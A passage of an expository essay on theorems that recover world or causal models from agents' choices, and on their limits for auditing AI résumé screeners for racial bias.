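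The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent earns 1 for interviewing a candidate who would do the job well, 0 for interviewing one who wouldn't, and 0.5 for interviewing nobody. We want to know the probability p that candidates would do well if everyone had taken a certain course. We tell the agent that with probability q it faces candidates who are all certain to do well, and otherwise candidates who have all taken the course. Interviewing is then worth q + (1 − q)p. If an optimal agent starts interviewing at q = 0.2, the two options must be equally good at that point, so

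0.2 + 0.8p = 0.5,

and p = 0.375. By varying the intervention, we can work out the rest of the causal model. An agent that makes slightly worse decisions gives a blurred answer. If it might switch when the options differ by as much as 0.04, all we learn is that p lies between 0.325 and 0.425.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves a related result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. Such an agent must have learned to predict how its environment responds to its actions, and the longer the goals it can reliably achieve, the more accurate its predictions must be. Suppose an agent can bet either that an action will succeed at most k times in 100 attempts or that it will succeed more often. If it switches bets at around k = 30, it is acting on a success rate of about 0.3. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*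 (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

These theorems are less useful to an auditor of a résumé screener than the papers' titles suggest. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that looks only one step ahead, as a screener judging one résumé at a time does, can be optimal without learning how its actions change the world. The 2024 theorem covers single decisions, but it requires competence under many changes to the environment. A screener whose racial gap grows from 2% to 11% when someone pastes in a description of the company's culture has not shown such robustness.

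Even a perfectly robust agent would have learned only the probabilities of outcomes under interventions. The uniform and mixed models of the law-school applicants agree on all of these probabilities, so an agent could adapt to every change in its environment without determining which model is true. Even if the auditor recovered the agent's full causal model, they might still not know whether an individual applicant would have received the same decision had they been of another race.

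The theorems also take the variables as given, while a screener's developers never specify any. An auditor who enforces a rule about race must identify which of the model's learned variables, if any, represents race. The direction that Karvonen and Marks edited is a good candidate, because flattening it removed the effects of both names and colleges. But OLMo-2 responded to African American English without inferring that the writer was Black. If it relied on variables for grammar or formality, editing the race variable would not remove that response, and a rule that named only race would not settle whether the response was allowed.
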